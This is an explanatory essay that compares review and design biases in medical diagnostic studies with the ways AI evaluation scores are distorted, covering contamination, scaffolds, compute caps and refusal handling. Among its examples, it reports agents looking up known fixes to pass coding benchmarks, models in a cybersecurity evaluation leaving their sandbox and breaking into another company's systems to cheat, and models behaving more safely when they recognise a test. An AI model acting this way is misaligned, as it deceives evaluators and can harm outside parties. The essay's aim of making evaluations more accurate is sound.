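The diagnostic software compares a patient's symptoms with a database of each disease's symptoms and ranks the diseases by how well they match. Researchers often test it on patients from published case reports. The database's curators also read case reports and add the symptoms they find to the disease's entry. The same report can therefore supply both a test case and the listed symptoms that the software uses to diagnose it.

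Ahmed and colleagues tested 991 cases on two versions of the database: the last version before the database cited the patient's case report, and the first version that cited it. They scored each case by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right disease comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. They also repeated the test after removing everything that cited the report.

| | Before the database cited the report | After |
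|---|---|---|
| Full database | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Report's evidence removed | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The database also changed in other ways between the two versions, so the researchers compared the two rows. The score rose by 0.58 with the report's evidence and fell by 0.21 without it, a difference of 0.79. For control reports, which the database had not begun to cite, the change over the same period was only 0.002, so general growth of the database does not explain the gain.

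The figure of 0.79 probably exaggerates the dependence on a single report, because the researchers deleted every entry that cited the report, even when other publications supported the same symptom. That is one reason the score fell to 0.05 instead of returning to 0.26. When they removed only the entries that relied on the report alone, the difference was 0.37, still larger than the original score.

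In AI evaluations, the closest parallel is a model that saw the test's answers during training, as happened with some SWE-bench Verified problems. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. A different version occurs when an AI model writes the answer key and later grades against it. The grader is likely to accept any mistake in the key, so checking the grader against the key will overstate its accuracy. If the model under test is the same model or a closely related one, it may repeat the mistakes and gain marks for them. An unrelated model that gives the right answer where the key is wrong will lose marks and look less capable than it is.

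How much this matters for safety depends on the claim. Ahmed and colleagues accept that a doctor's assistant should have access to all current knowledge, and object only to using such a test as evidence of diagnostic skill on new cases. Likewise, a model that has memorised a published route to a dangerous product can help someone follow it, even if the model could not have worked out the steps itself. Removing memorised tasks gives a better measure of what the model could do with a new problem, but it can make the model look safer than it is when the threat relies on published methods.

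## Information available to the model and to the grader

A model that has seen the test answers has information it would lack on a new task. In medicine, the concern is mostly that the people who read the tests have too much or too little information, which is called review bias.

Two of the three forms of review bias usually make the index test look more accurate than it is. In the first, someone reads the index test already knowing the diagnosis. Pavlou and colleagues note that this bias is greatest when the reading is subjective. They describe a well-designed study in which two radiologists read CT images for bladder tumours before anyone examined the bladder with a camera. In the second form, someone makes the diagnosis already knowing the index test's result, and a positive result may prompt a more careful search for disease.

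In the third form, readers have more or less clinical information than they would in practice, which can raise or lower their measured accuracy. In the cervical smear study described earlier, knowing the women's history raised the pathologists' sensitivity in the referral clinics but lowered it in screening. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to readers with similar information.

In all these examples, the extra information affects only the reading. A biopsy report can change how a radiologist reads a scan, but it does not change the tumour. An AI model, however, produces the work that the grader marks, and its work is better if it has the answer. The grader is right to pass a correct answer, so the corrections for imperfect graders do not help. The error occurs at the model level, when someone concludes that the model would do as well on a new task. Extra information causes false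 positives and lowers the evaluation's specificity, while missing information causes false negatives and lowers its sensitivity.

### Test items in the training data

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of training on test items by deliberately adding them to a small model's training data. A copy of the model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A second copy, trained on about 14,000 examples that included all six benchmarks in full, each repeated three times, averaged 53.3%. A third, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, reached 61.2%, so training on many more ordinary examples raised scores more than training on the benchmarks did.

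Outsiders rarely know what a released model trained on, so they alter the test items and look for a drop in the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a comparison on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. The altered versions had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

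DeepSWE should have been hard to memorise. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects. *TestJack* (2026) dates version 1.0 to about 1 June 2026, only five months before the results on the altered tasks.

The drop does not prove that either model had seen the test items. Developers may have trained on similar tasks, or the alterations may have made the tasks harder. Rewording alone can also change a score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, tested seven small models on eight sets of tasks and found a systematic shift in 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task set. The largest shifts were about 15 percentage points, in both directions. If the direction were random, two models' scores would both fall a quarter of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the drop because the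 makers of the altered tasks had already found sharp falls for many other agents.

Verbatim recall is more direct evidence. After answering a test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and its rank among four models fell from first to last.

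That adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it also remembers. The published figures allow a gentler adjustment. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, and 17.2% when the leaked items were counted as wrong. The other items made up 19.9% of the set, so ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups were equally hard, leakage added about 5 points to the score, while the harsh adjustment removed 74. The true effect could be larger, because the check required an exact match and would miss items that ERNIE had seen but could not recite.

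### Answers within reach during the test

A model with internet access may be able to look up the answer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that in 63% of its successes the model had retrieved the known fix. It usually found the fix on the public web and sometimes in the project history stored in the test environment. When Cursor blocked access to both, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

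Older models gained much less from open access, so leaked answers also exaggerated progress. Cursor's results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show this:

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

Between the first and last of these models, the score rose by 15 points in the open environment and by 6 in the sealed one. Some of the difference may come from legitimate use of online documentation, which sealing the environment also cut off. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it also reported that its own model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

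The share of retrieved answers is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. In 57% of its attempts, Opus 4.8 reproduced a fix that it had found on the public web, yet it lost only 14 points in the sealed environment, so it was able to solve most of those problems itself. In general,

inflation = share of items with the answer in reach × (success rate with the answer − success rate without it).

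*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. For 60 of 100 medical exam questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. Web search raised its score only from 97% to 99%, because there was almost no room to improve.

Leaked answers inflate a score by a much larger factor when models rarely solve the tasks, as is often the case in dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose a model can solve 5% of the tasks unaided and finds the answers to another 20%. Its score would be about 25%, five times its real success rate.

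In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated test environment, broken into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Hints in the task

The task description can contain part of the answer. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on simulated attacks against web applications and company networks. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. More concrete hints raised these rates to 33.0% and 46.3%.

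Whether the lower or higher figure applies depends on who is using the model. An employee may already know how the company's network is laid out, while an outsider would have to discover it. Always giving the model the hint therefore overstates what it can do for the outsider, and never giving it understates what it can do for the employee. Liu and colleagues report both results, so readers can use the one that matches the threat they are assessing.

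The same hint can also help one model much more than another. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), models managed simulated workers who were building desk lamps in Cairo. Without a hint, Claude Opus 5.5 delivered an average of 2.2 lamps per trial and GPT-6.1 Sol delivered 1.0. When they received a one-page note from a "previous project manager" on where to buy parts and who could wire them, Opus delivered 4.6 and Sol delivered 9.2. Sol gained more partly because Ahmed and Khalil wrote the note to address mistakes that Sol had made. Evaluators who refine their prompts while watching one model may likewise give that model an advantage over others.

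### Information that a real user would have

Evaluators who cut off the internet to prevent leaks also remove help that real users have. Wang and colleagues tested the web-search agent Tongyi DeepResearch with and without search. Without it, the agent's score fell from 40.6% to 28.5% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, and from 24.8% to 15.4% on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

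Leaked answers explain little of these differences. The researchers detected them for only 23 of the 2,450 MedXpertQA questions and 3 of the 149 questions in the second benchmark. Even if every leak turned a wrong answer into a right one, leaks would account for about one of the 12 points on MedXpertQA and two of the 9 on the second benchmark. The detector found 83% of the leaks in a check on another benchmark, so the true numbers may be slightly higher. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, the researchers found leaked answers for about a quarter of the questions, which could account for the whole 15-point gain from search.

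Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation on the Humanity's Last Exam questions at up to 4%. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on the 77 questions for which searches returned no trace of a benchmark. Those 77 may have been harder, and a 4-point gap could easily arise by chance with so few questions.

Users can also supply missing details as the work goes on. Some of the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, for example, had tests for features that the description did not mention, and the models, unlike a programmer, could not ask about them.

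Letting a model ask the user questions does not always help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. For four models, runs in which the agent asked a question went better than runs on the same tasks in which it did not, but for five models they went worse. Only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. In addition, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. In one typical failure, the users asked for data from 2025 or 2026 when the website had data only for 2024. An evaluator who adds a simulated user to make a test more realistic therefore needs to check that user's answers.

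### When a model recognises a test

A model may also infer that it is being tested. The nearest medical parallel is white-coat hypertension, in which a patient's blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often models recognize evaluations by asking them, after an interaction, whether it had been one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. The rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models. An evaluator who counted only those mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common.

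These detection rates are sensitivities, which mean little without the matching specificities. A model that called every conversation a test would detect 100% of tests but could not tell them apart from ordinary use. The question may also prompt a model to consider a possibility that played no part in its work. A third method is to look for a distinction between evaluation and deployment in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this distinction in all six of the open-weight models it examined. That shows the information is present in the model, but not how often it changes what the model does.

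If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, its score describes how it behaves when it believes it is being tested, which may differ from how it behaves with users. Several models tend to behave more safely when they mention being tested, so a safety evaluation could make a model look safer than it is. The effect on capability scores is less clear. A model that becomes more cautious may refuse tasks it would carry out for a user, which lowers its score. In one of Cursor's tests, an agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began looking for the fix, which could raise the score. Correcting a score for this requires knowing both how often the model recognises tests and how much that changes the result.

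### What the grader knows

Knowing whose answer is being marked can bias an AI evaluation, much as knowing the diagnosis can bias the reading of a scan. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, isolated this effect from writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then marked the sets on a 7-point scale. They gave an average of about 4.9 to sets labelled as their own and 4.5 to sets labelled as another language model's. The true source made almost no difference, and all ten judges gave higher marks under the "own" label.

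Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. Hiding the source therefore removed most of the problem in this experiment.

Model names may have larger effects. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had three models judge 30 blog posts labelled with the true model name, a false one or none. The name "Claude" tended to raise marks and "Gemini" to lower them. False names shifted the votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points and the quality ratings by up to 12. With only ten topics and three judges, the largest of these shifts may be partly due to chance. *Same Text, Different Filename*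 (2026) found a much smaller lasting preference for texts whose filenames suggested a human author. The larger effects it found in particular contexts varied too much to predict.

All three experiments used work with no single right answer, so the effects are probably smaller when a grader only has to check whether a program runs. Dangerous-capability evaluations include both kinds of task. Grading a plan for a laboratory procedure takes judgement, and a shift of 0.4 on a 7-point scale could move a borderline plan across the pass mark.

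A reference answer can help a grader spot mistakes in a difficult subject, but it can also lead the grader to reject a correct answer that differs from it. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) offers indirect evidence of the harm faulty reference answers can do. It corrected the reference answers, wording and grading rules of a benchmark of office tasks, and GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% with no change in the model. The fixes affected about 14% of the tasks. Because the paper changed several things at once, the 8-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the reference answers alone.

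### The cost of each remedy

Evaluators can easily remove model names and scramble filenames to hide the source of an answer from graders, but writing style is harder to disguise. Even in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, where the judges saw no prose by the models, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time. Blinding could also remove information that some graders need. To detect cheating, a grader has to see how the model reached its answer. Cursor's auditor saw the full record of each attempt but not the pass-or-fail result, which could have biased the audit.

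Fresh test items take more work and do not stay fresh for long. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used questions kept private until publication, and warned that a new benchmark may be partly contaminated within a few months. Developers can remove test items from their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes doing this, but acknowledges that the method cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

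Keeping items private permanently protects them longer. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, though it calls this approach resource-intensive. Outsiders also cannot check private items. SWE-bench Verified kept many faults despite expert review, and a private test could have as many without anyone outside the company finding them. Giving independent auditors access under a confidentiality agreement would help, but would somewhat increase the risk of leaks. Scores on new items also cannot be compared with earlier scores unless evaluators rerun the older models.

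Sealing the test environment prevents lookups but can also hide real ability, about 11 points on MedXpertQA and 7 on the Humanity's Last Exam questions after allowing for the leaks that the researchers detected. Wang and colleagues propose giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search. That would preserve most of the benefit of search if the collection contained what a user would find, but somebody would have to build it and keep the answers out. An option that takes less work is to run the test both ways and read the successful attempts from the open version. For a safety decision, relying on the sealed score alone is riskier than relying on the open score alone, because the sealed score can miss what a model could do for a user with a browser.

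Tasks drawn from real use better match the information and obstacles a model will meet. To build Memphis, Ahmed and Khalil first had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two real workers in Cairo for five shifts, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds for parts, transport and technicians. The attempt produced two lamps. They then used the records to build a simulation, in which each trial takes Sol between 4 and 10 hours. One real attempt left many facts about the city uncertain. For example, technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, and the researchers calculate that they would need about 13 such attempts to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points.

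Real tasks can also bring back the problem of leaked answers. SWE-bench took its problems from real bug reports, so the solutions were online. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators cannot watch models assist real attacks. The nearest substitute is a record of a past attack, and models may already have trained on any record that is public.

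## Tools, effort and the way the test is run

The accuracy of a medical test depends on the whole procedure, including the equipment, the person using it and the cutoff for a positive result. An experienced specialist with a new ultrasound machine may find tumours that a trainee with an old one misses, and either of them will report more disease if they lower the size at which a lump counts as suspicious. The published sensitivity may therefore not hold at a hospital with older machines, less practised staff or a different cutoff.

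An AI model's score also depends on the scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps), the prompts, the computing budget and the number of tries that evaluators choose. Poor elicitation, meaning a setup that doesn't bring out what the model can do, lowers the score. Choosing among setups by their results on the same test can make the score too high.

### The same tasks under two test systems

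In January 2026 METR moved its time-horizon tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). To check whether the move changed the results, it compared five models' horizons on its older task suite under both systems. The table gives the estimated horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
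|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

The wide intervals overlap for every model, but they overstate the noise when the scores being compared share tasks, as they did with METR's change of task suite. METR therefore also compared each model's two scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. The other three differences, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's 42-minute gain under Inspect, were not significant. If the five comparisons were independent, two or more would be significant by chance only about 2% of the time. METR took the result as reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but it did not find out why.

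The advantage did not carry over to METR's enlarged suite, where o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect, and GPT-4o had 6 minutes and 5. Switching between these two general-purpose systems changed the estimates by about a third at most, and not in a consistent direction.

### A setup that discards the model's reasoning

Scaffolds can matter far more than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly on them. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game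 again each time.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's maker later found an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. The standard setup lets any company's model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Across six levels of reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with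 the adapter.

The better setup, which used the adapter, also cost less at every level of effort. At the highest level, the adapter run cost about $17,000 and the standard run about $26,000. Weak elicitation therefore does not always save money, and spending more on a poor scaffold does not necessarily make up for its weaknesses.

The gap remained when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That model scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. The order of the leading models also depends on the setup:

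| Model | Provider adapter | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. The list does not label it as an adapter score, but it presumably is one, because it is well above the best standard score. The same list gives GPT-5.6 7.8% in July and GPT-6 99.95% in September. The July score used the official setup and the September score used the adapter, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and a better scaffold. Using the standard score for both models, the difference is 55 points.

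ARC Prize defended its standard setup as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But identical treatment can favour some models. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that under an earlier prompt, GPT and Gemini models replied with only an action, while other models reasoned aloud first. ARC Prize changed the prompt because the old one limited what the test could detect.

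### Computing budget and number of tries

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and count an attempt as failed when it reaches the cap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the performance that such caps miss. The team, most of them at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they used budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. When a conversation grew long, the scaffold summarized the earlier part so that the model could continue. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the experiment it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement.

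Scores kept rising well past the usual computing budgets on cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath (mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). On HealthBench (medical conversations), every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

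The effect of the token cap on AISI's hacking tasks was large enough to change a safety decision. AISI estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A developer with an 8-hour threshold would place the same models well below or well above it, depending on the cap. Lyptus Research found a similar effect. According to The Decoder, it estimated GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon on hacking tasks at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

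Caps have this effect because long tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, an hour of human work corresponds to millions of tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first and barely affects short ones. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with a larger budget.

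A token cap can also make progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend AISI measured in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Even the larger budget may be too small. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found no plateau in performance as computing increased. The gains were roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by about the same amount.

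A generous test can also give models help that a user would lack. In the hacking tests, the model learned whether it had succeeded. That is fair for many attacks, because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it would be less fair for a biology protocol, where the user might not learn of an error until after weeks in the laboratory. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback on correctness helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but a person with a hard academic question seldom has anyone who can check hundreds of answers.

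A model's score also depends on how evaluators combine several tries. If it solves a problem in 3 of 10 tries, its score on that problem is 30% when they average the tries, 100% when one success is enough and 0% when they take the majority result. Averaging is appropriate for a user who can make only one attempt, while counting any success is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying, provided that failures have little consequence and successes are easy to recognise.

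### Trying too few setups, or keeping the luckiest

A test run with one untuned prompt and a basic scaffold gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because better settings may exist and poor ones rarely make a model look more capable than it is. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that a provider may also degrade a model by serving it with compressed weights, software bugs or a shorter context. It advises evaluators to check a few results against the developer's published scores before a full run.

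The natural remedy is to try many setups and keep the best, but this overstates ability if evaluators choose the setup and report its score on the same tasks. For example, if a test has 50 tasks and each of 20 setups gives the model a 40% chance of solving any task, luck will spread the scores around 40%, and the highest will average about 53%. A single setup would reach a 50% pass mark about 10% of the time, while the best of the 20 would reach it 87% of the time. On 50 new tasks, the winning setup's expected score would still be 40%. Choosing a diagnostic cutoff after seeing the data inflates a medical test's estimated accuracy in the same way.

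The error shrinks as the test grows. With 500 tasks instead of 50, the best of the 20 setups would score about 44%. The error also matters less when the setups differ greatly. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six adapter scores, but its lead over the standard setup cannot be due to luck, because the lowest adapter score was 34 points above the highest standard score.

Evaluators can avoid the error by choosing the setup on one group of tasks and reporting its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, then 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. When the test is small, that leaves few tasks for the final score. If 25 of 100 tasks were held back for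 it, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

A full test of a dangerous capability may contain only a handful of long tasks, which may be too few to split cleanly. Evaluators could then report the average and best scores across the setups they tried, along with the number of setups. In the example, the best score of 53% would look like a reliable result if the number of setups were left out, but a reader who knew it was the best of 20, with an average of 40%, could tell that luck might account for the difference.

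Having many setups gives an attacker a real advantage if they can run all 20 against a target and see which one works. The chance that at least one succeeds can then be far above 53%. It is still a mistake to treat the luckiest setup's score as its success rate on the next job.

### Refusals, crashes and time-outs

Some attempts end without a usable result, and organisations handle them differently. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single response exceeded 90 minutes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that when a model could not produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks counted as wrong. But when time-outs stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from finishing ARC-AGI-2 at its highest effort setting, ARC Prize left that score out.

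The choice can decide whether a model passes a threshold. In this invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at dangerous tasks. It succeeds in 45 and fails in 25. Of the other 30, it refuses 20, runs out of time on 6 and loses 4 to server crashes. The evaluators later repeat the crashed attempts, which yields 2 successes, and give the timed-out ones a larger budget, which yields 2 more. They then run the 20 refused tasks on a version of the model trained to refuse less, and it solves 6.

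| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count all 30 as failures | 45 of 100, or 45% |
| Drop crashes; count refusals and time-outs as failures | 45 of 96, or 47% |
| Drop crashes and refusals; count time-outs as failures | 45 of 76, or 59% |
| Drop all 30 | 45 of 70, or 64% |
| Settle all 30 with further runs | 55 of 100, or 55% |

With a threshold of 50%, the first two rules clear the model and the others flag it. Counting all 30 unfinished attempts as failures assumes that none would have succeeded. Dropping them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the finished attempts did, which is too high here because the model solves only a third of the 30. If the evaluators had settled none of these cases, they could say only that the true rate was between 45% and 75%.

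Evaluators can repeat crashed attempts or leave them out without much harm, unless long or complicated attempts crash more often. Time-outs result from the computing budget, so evaluators should count them as failures only if the intended users would face a similar limit.

Refusals can hide the ability that a test is meant to find. A developer often wants to know whether a model would be dangerous without safeguards, and refusal is one of those safeguards. A developer who records refusals as inability could wrongly conclude that the model needs no safeguards, because the existing ones worked during the test. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, sometimes with extra training in the capability of concern. It argues that even attackers with few resources can currently get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's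 restrictions) or basic retraining.

A low-refusal version is still a somewhat different model, and the extra training could add or damage abilities. It can also refuse in ways that are hard to notice, such as giving a vague answer or stopping early, and a grader will mark these as ordinary failures unless somebody reads the transcripts. If the evaluation is instead meant to predict what the finished product will do for an ordinary user, the original model is the right one to test, and its refusals should count as failures.

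### When a released model gets better tools

Even a correct result applies only to the tools that existed when the evaluators ran the test. A patient's disease may progress between two medical tests, whereas an AI model can become more capable after release without any change to its weights, as users find better prompts, write better scaffolds and connect it to new software. The Frontier Model Forum says that techniques often improve rapidly just after a release, and that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass it with later ones. An attacker might also combine a model that is good at generating ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, and succeed where either would fail alone.

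Falling token prices have a similar effect, as AISI points out. If the price fell to a twentieth of its level at release, someone who could once afford 2.5 million tokens per task could afford 50 million. As a rough estimate from AISI's hacking results, the reachable task length for a model at the frontier it measured would rise from about 2 hours to about 14, without any change to the model.

A negative result tends to become less reliable over time, while a positive result about an unchanged model usually remains valid unless the company withdraws a tool or adds safeguards.

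The Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited period, leaving some margin for better techniques, and stating in advance when to reassess. A scheduled date alone may come too late, because a new scaffold can raise scores within weeks. A developer could also retest when a public tool clearly beats the scaffold used in the original test. This would take less work than a new evaluation because the tasks and grading would already exist. However, the tasks might have leaked in the meantime.

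### Maximum effort or a realistic user

Evaluators can test what a model could do for a highly capable user or what it would do for a typical one, and the results can differ greatly. The Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations", which simulate a range of attackers, from sophisticated groups that can remove a model's restrictions to people with common tools and jailbreaks. It says the effort should match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve.

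The main argument for testing with maximum effort is that one skilled group may be enough to carry out a severe attack, so the average user's results are a poor measure of the danger. Skill also spreads more easily here than in medicine, because one programmer can publish a scaffold that thousands of people then use, while an experienced radiologist cannot copy decades of practice to every clinic. An evaluation that measures only what today's typical user can do may be out of date soon after someone publishes a better scaffold.

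One objection to testing at maximum effort is that evaluators never reach a true maximum, because they can always imagine a better scaffold or a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues describe their own deliberately simple methods as giving a lower bound on what such techniques can elicit. Maximum effort is also expensive, and it can raise concern about abilities that no plausible attacker could use. A model that needs 50 million tokens, expert prompts and a grader who confirms each correct answer may be of no use to a beginner.

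A realistic-user estimate avoids that problem but requires a good guess about the user. It suits decisions that depend on how many people could use an ability: how much harm to expect from the released product, which safeguards would stop the most likely misusers, or whether a company should rely on the model for its own work. For these decisions, evaluators should use ordinary prompts, the product's tools and the budget people actually pay for, and count refusals as they occur.

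The maximum-effort estimate suits decisions about whether a model needs safeguards at all, and especially about whether to publish its weights, which nobody can reverse. If a serious attempt to elicit a dangerous ability fails, less capable users will almost certainly fail too, so the developer has little need to run a separate realistic-user test for that ability. If the attempt succeeds, the realistic-user test becomes useful because it indicates whether only a few experts could use the ability or anyone with an account could.

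Neither estimate replaces a standard setup for comparing models. A developer that tunes its scaffold heavily for a new model and reuses old results for the previous one will overstate the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve, which indicates what both well-funded groups and people with little money could do. The curve covers only differences in budget, so evaluators would still have to vary the prompts and tools to learn how much the results depend on the user's skill.

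## How far the medical evidence carries over to AI

Medical researchers have measured how much faults in study design distort the apparent accuracy of diagnostic tests. Their results give some idea of which biases matter most, but they come from hundreds of studies that each had a reference standard, and AI evaluators have nothing similar. AI abilities also differ from diseases in ways that limit the comparison.

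### The size of the biases in medicine

Researchers usually express the size of a bias through the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) / specificity].

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the odds among people without it. A test no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The scan in the first two-by-two table, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, has a ratio of 9 ÷ 0.25, or 36.

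The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a design fault divided by the diagnostic odds ratio in studies of the same test without that fault. A value of 3 means that the faulty studies report an odds ratio three times as high. If the scan's figures came from such a study, its real odds ratio would be 12. If its specificity were still 80%, its real sensitivity would be 75%, so it would miss one sick patient in four instead of one in ten.

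*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. In 2006 a team that included one of the same researchers published an analysis of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which the earlier team had used. The table gives relative diagnostic odds ratios with 95% intervals. Values above 1 mean the fault makes a test look better than it is.

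| Design feature | Lijmer and colleagues, 1999 | Larger analysis, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of sick and healthy people | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3), for severe cases and healthy controls |
| Different reference standards for positives and negatives | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | About 1.6, not significant |
| Reference standard read with knowledge of the test result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | Too poorly reported to judge |
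| Non-consecutive patients | No effect on average | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
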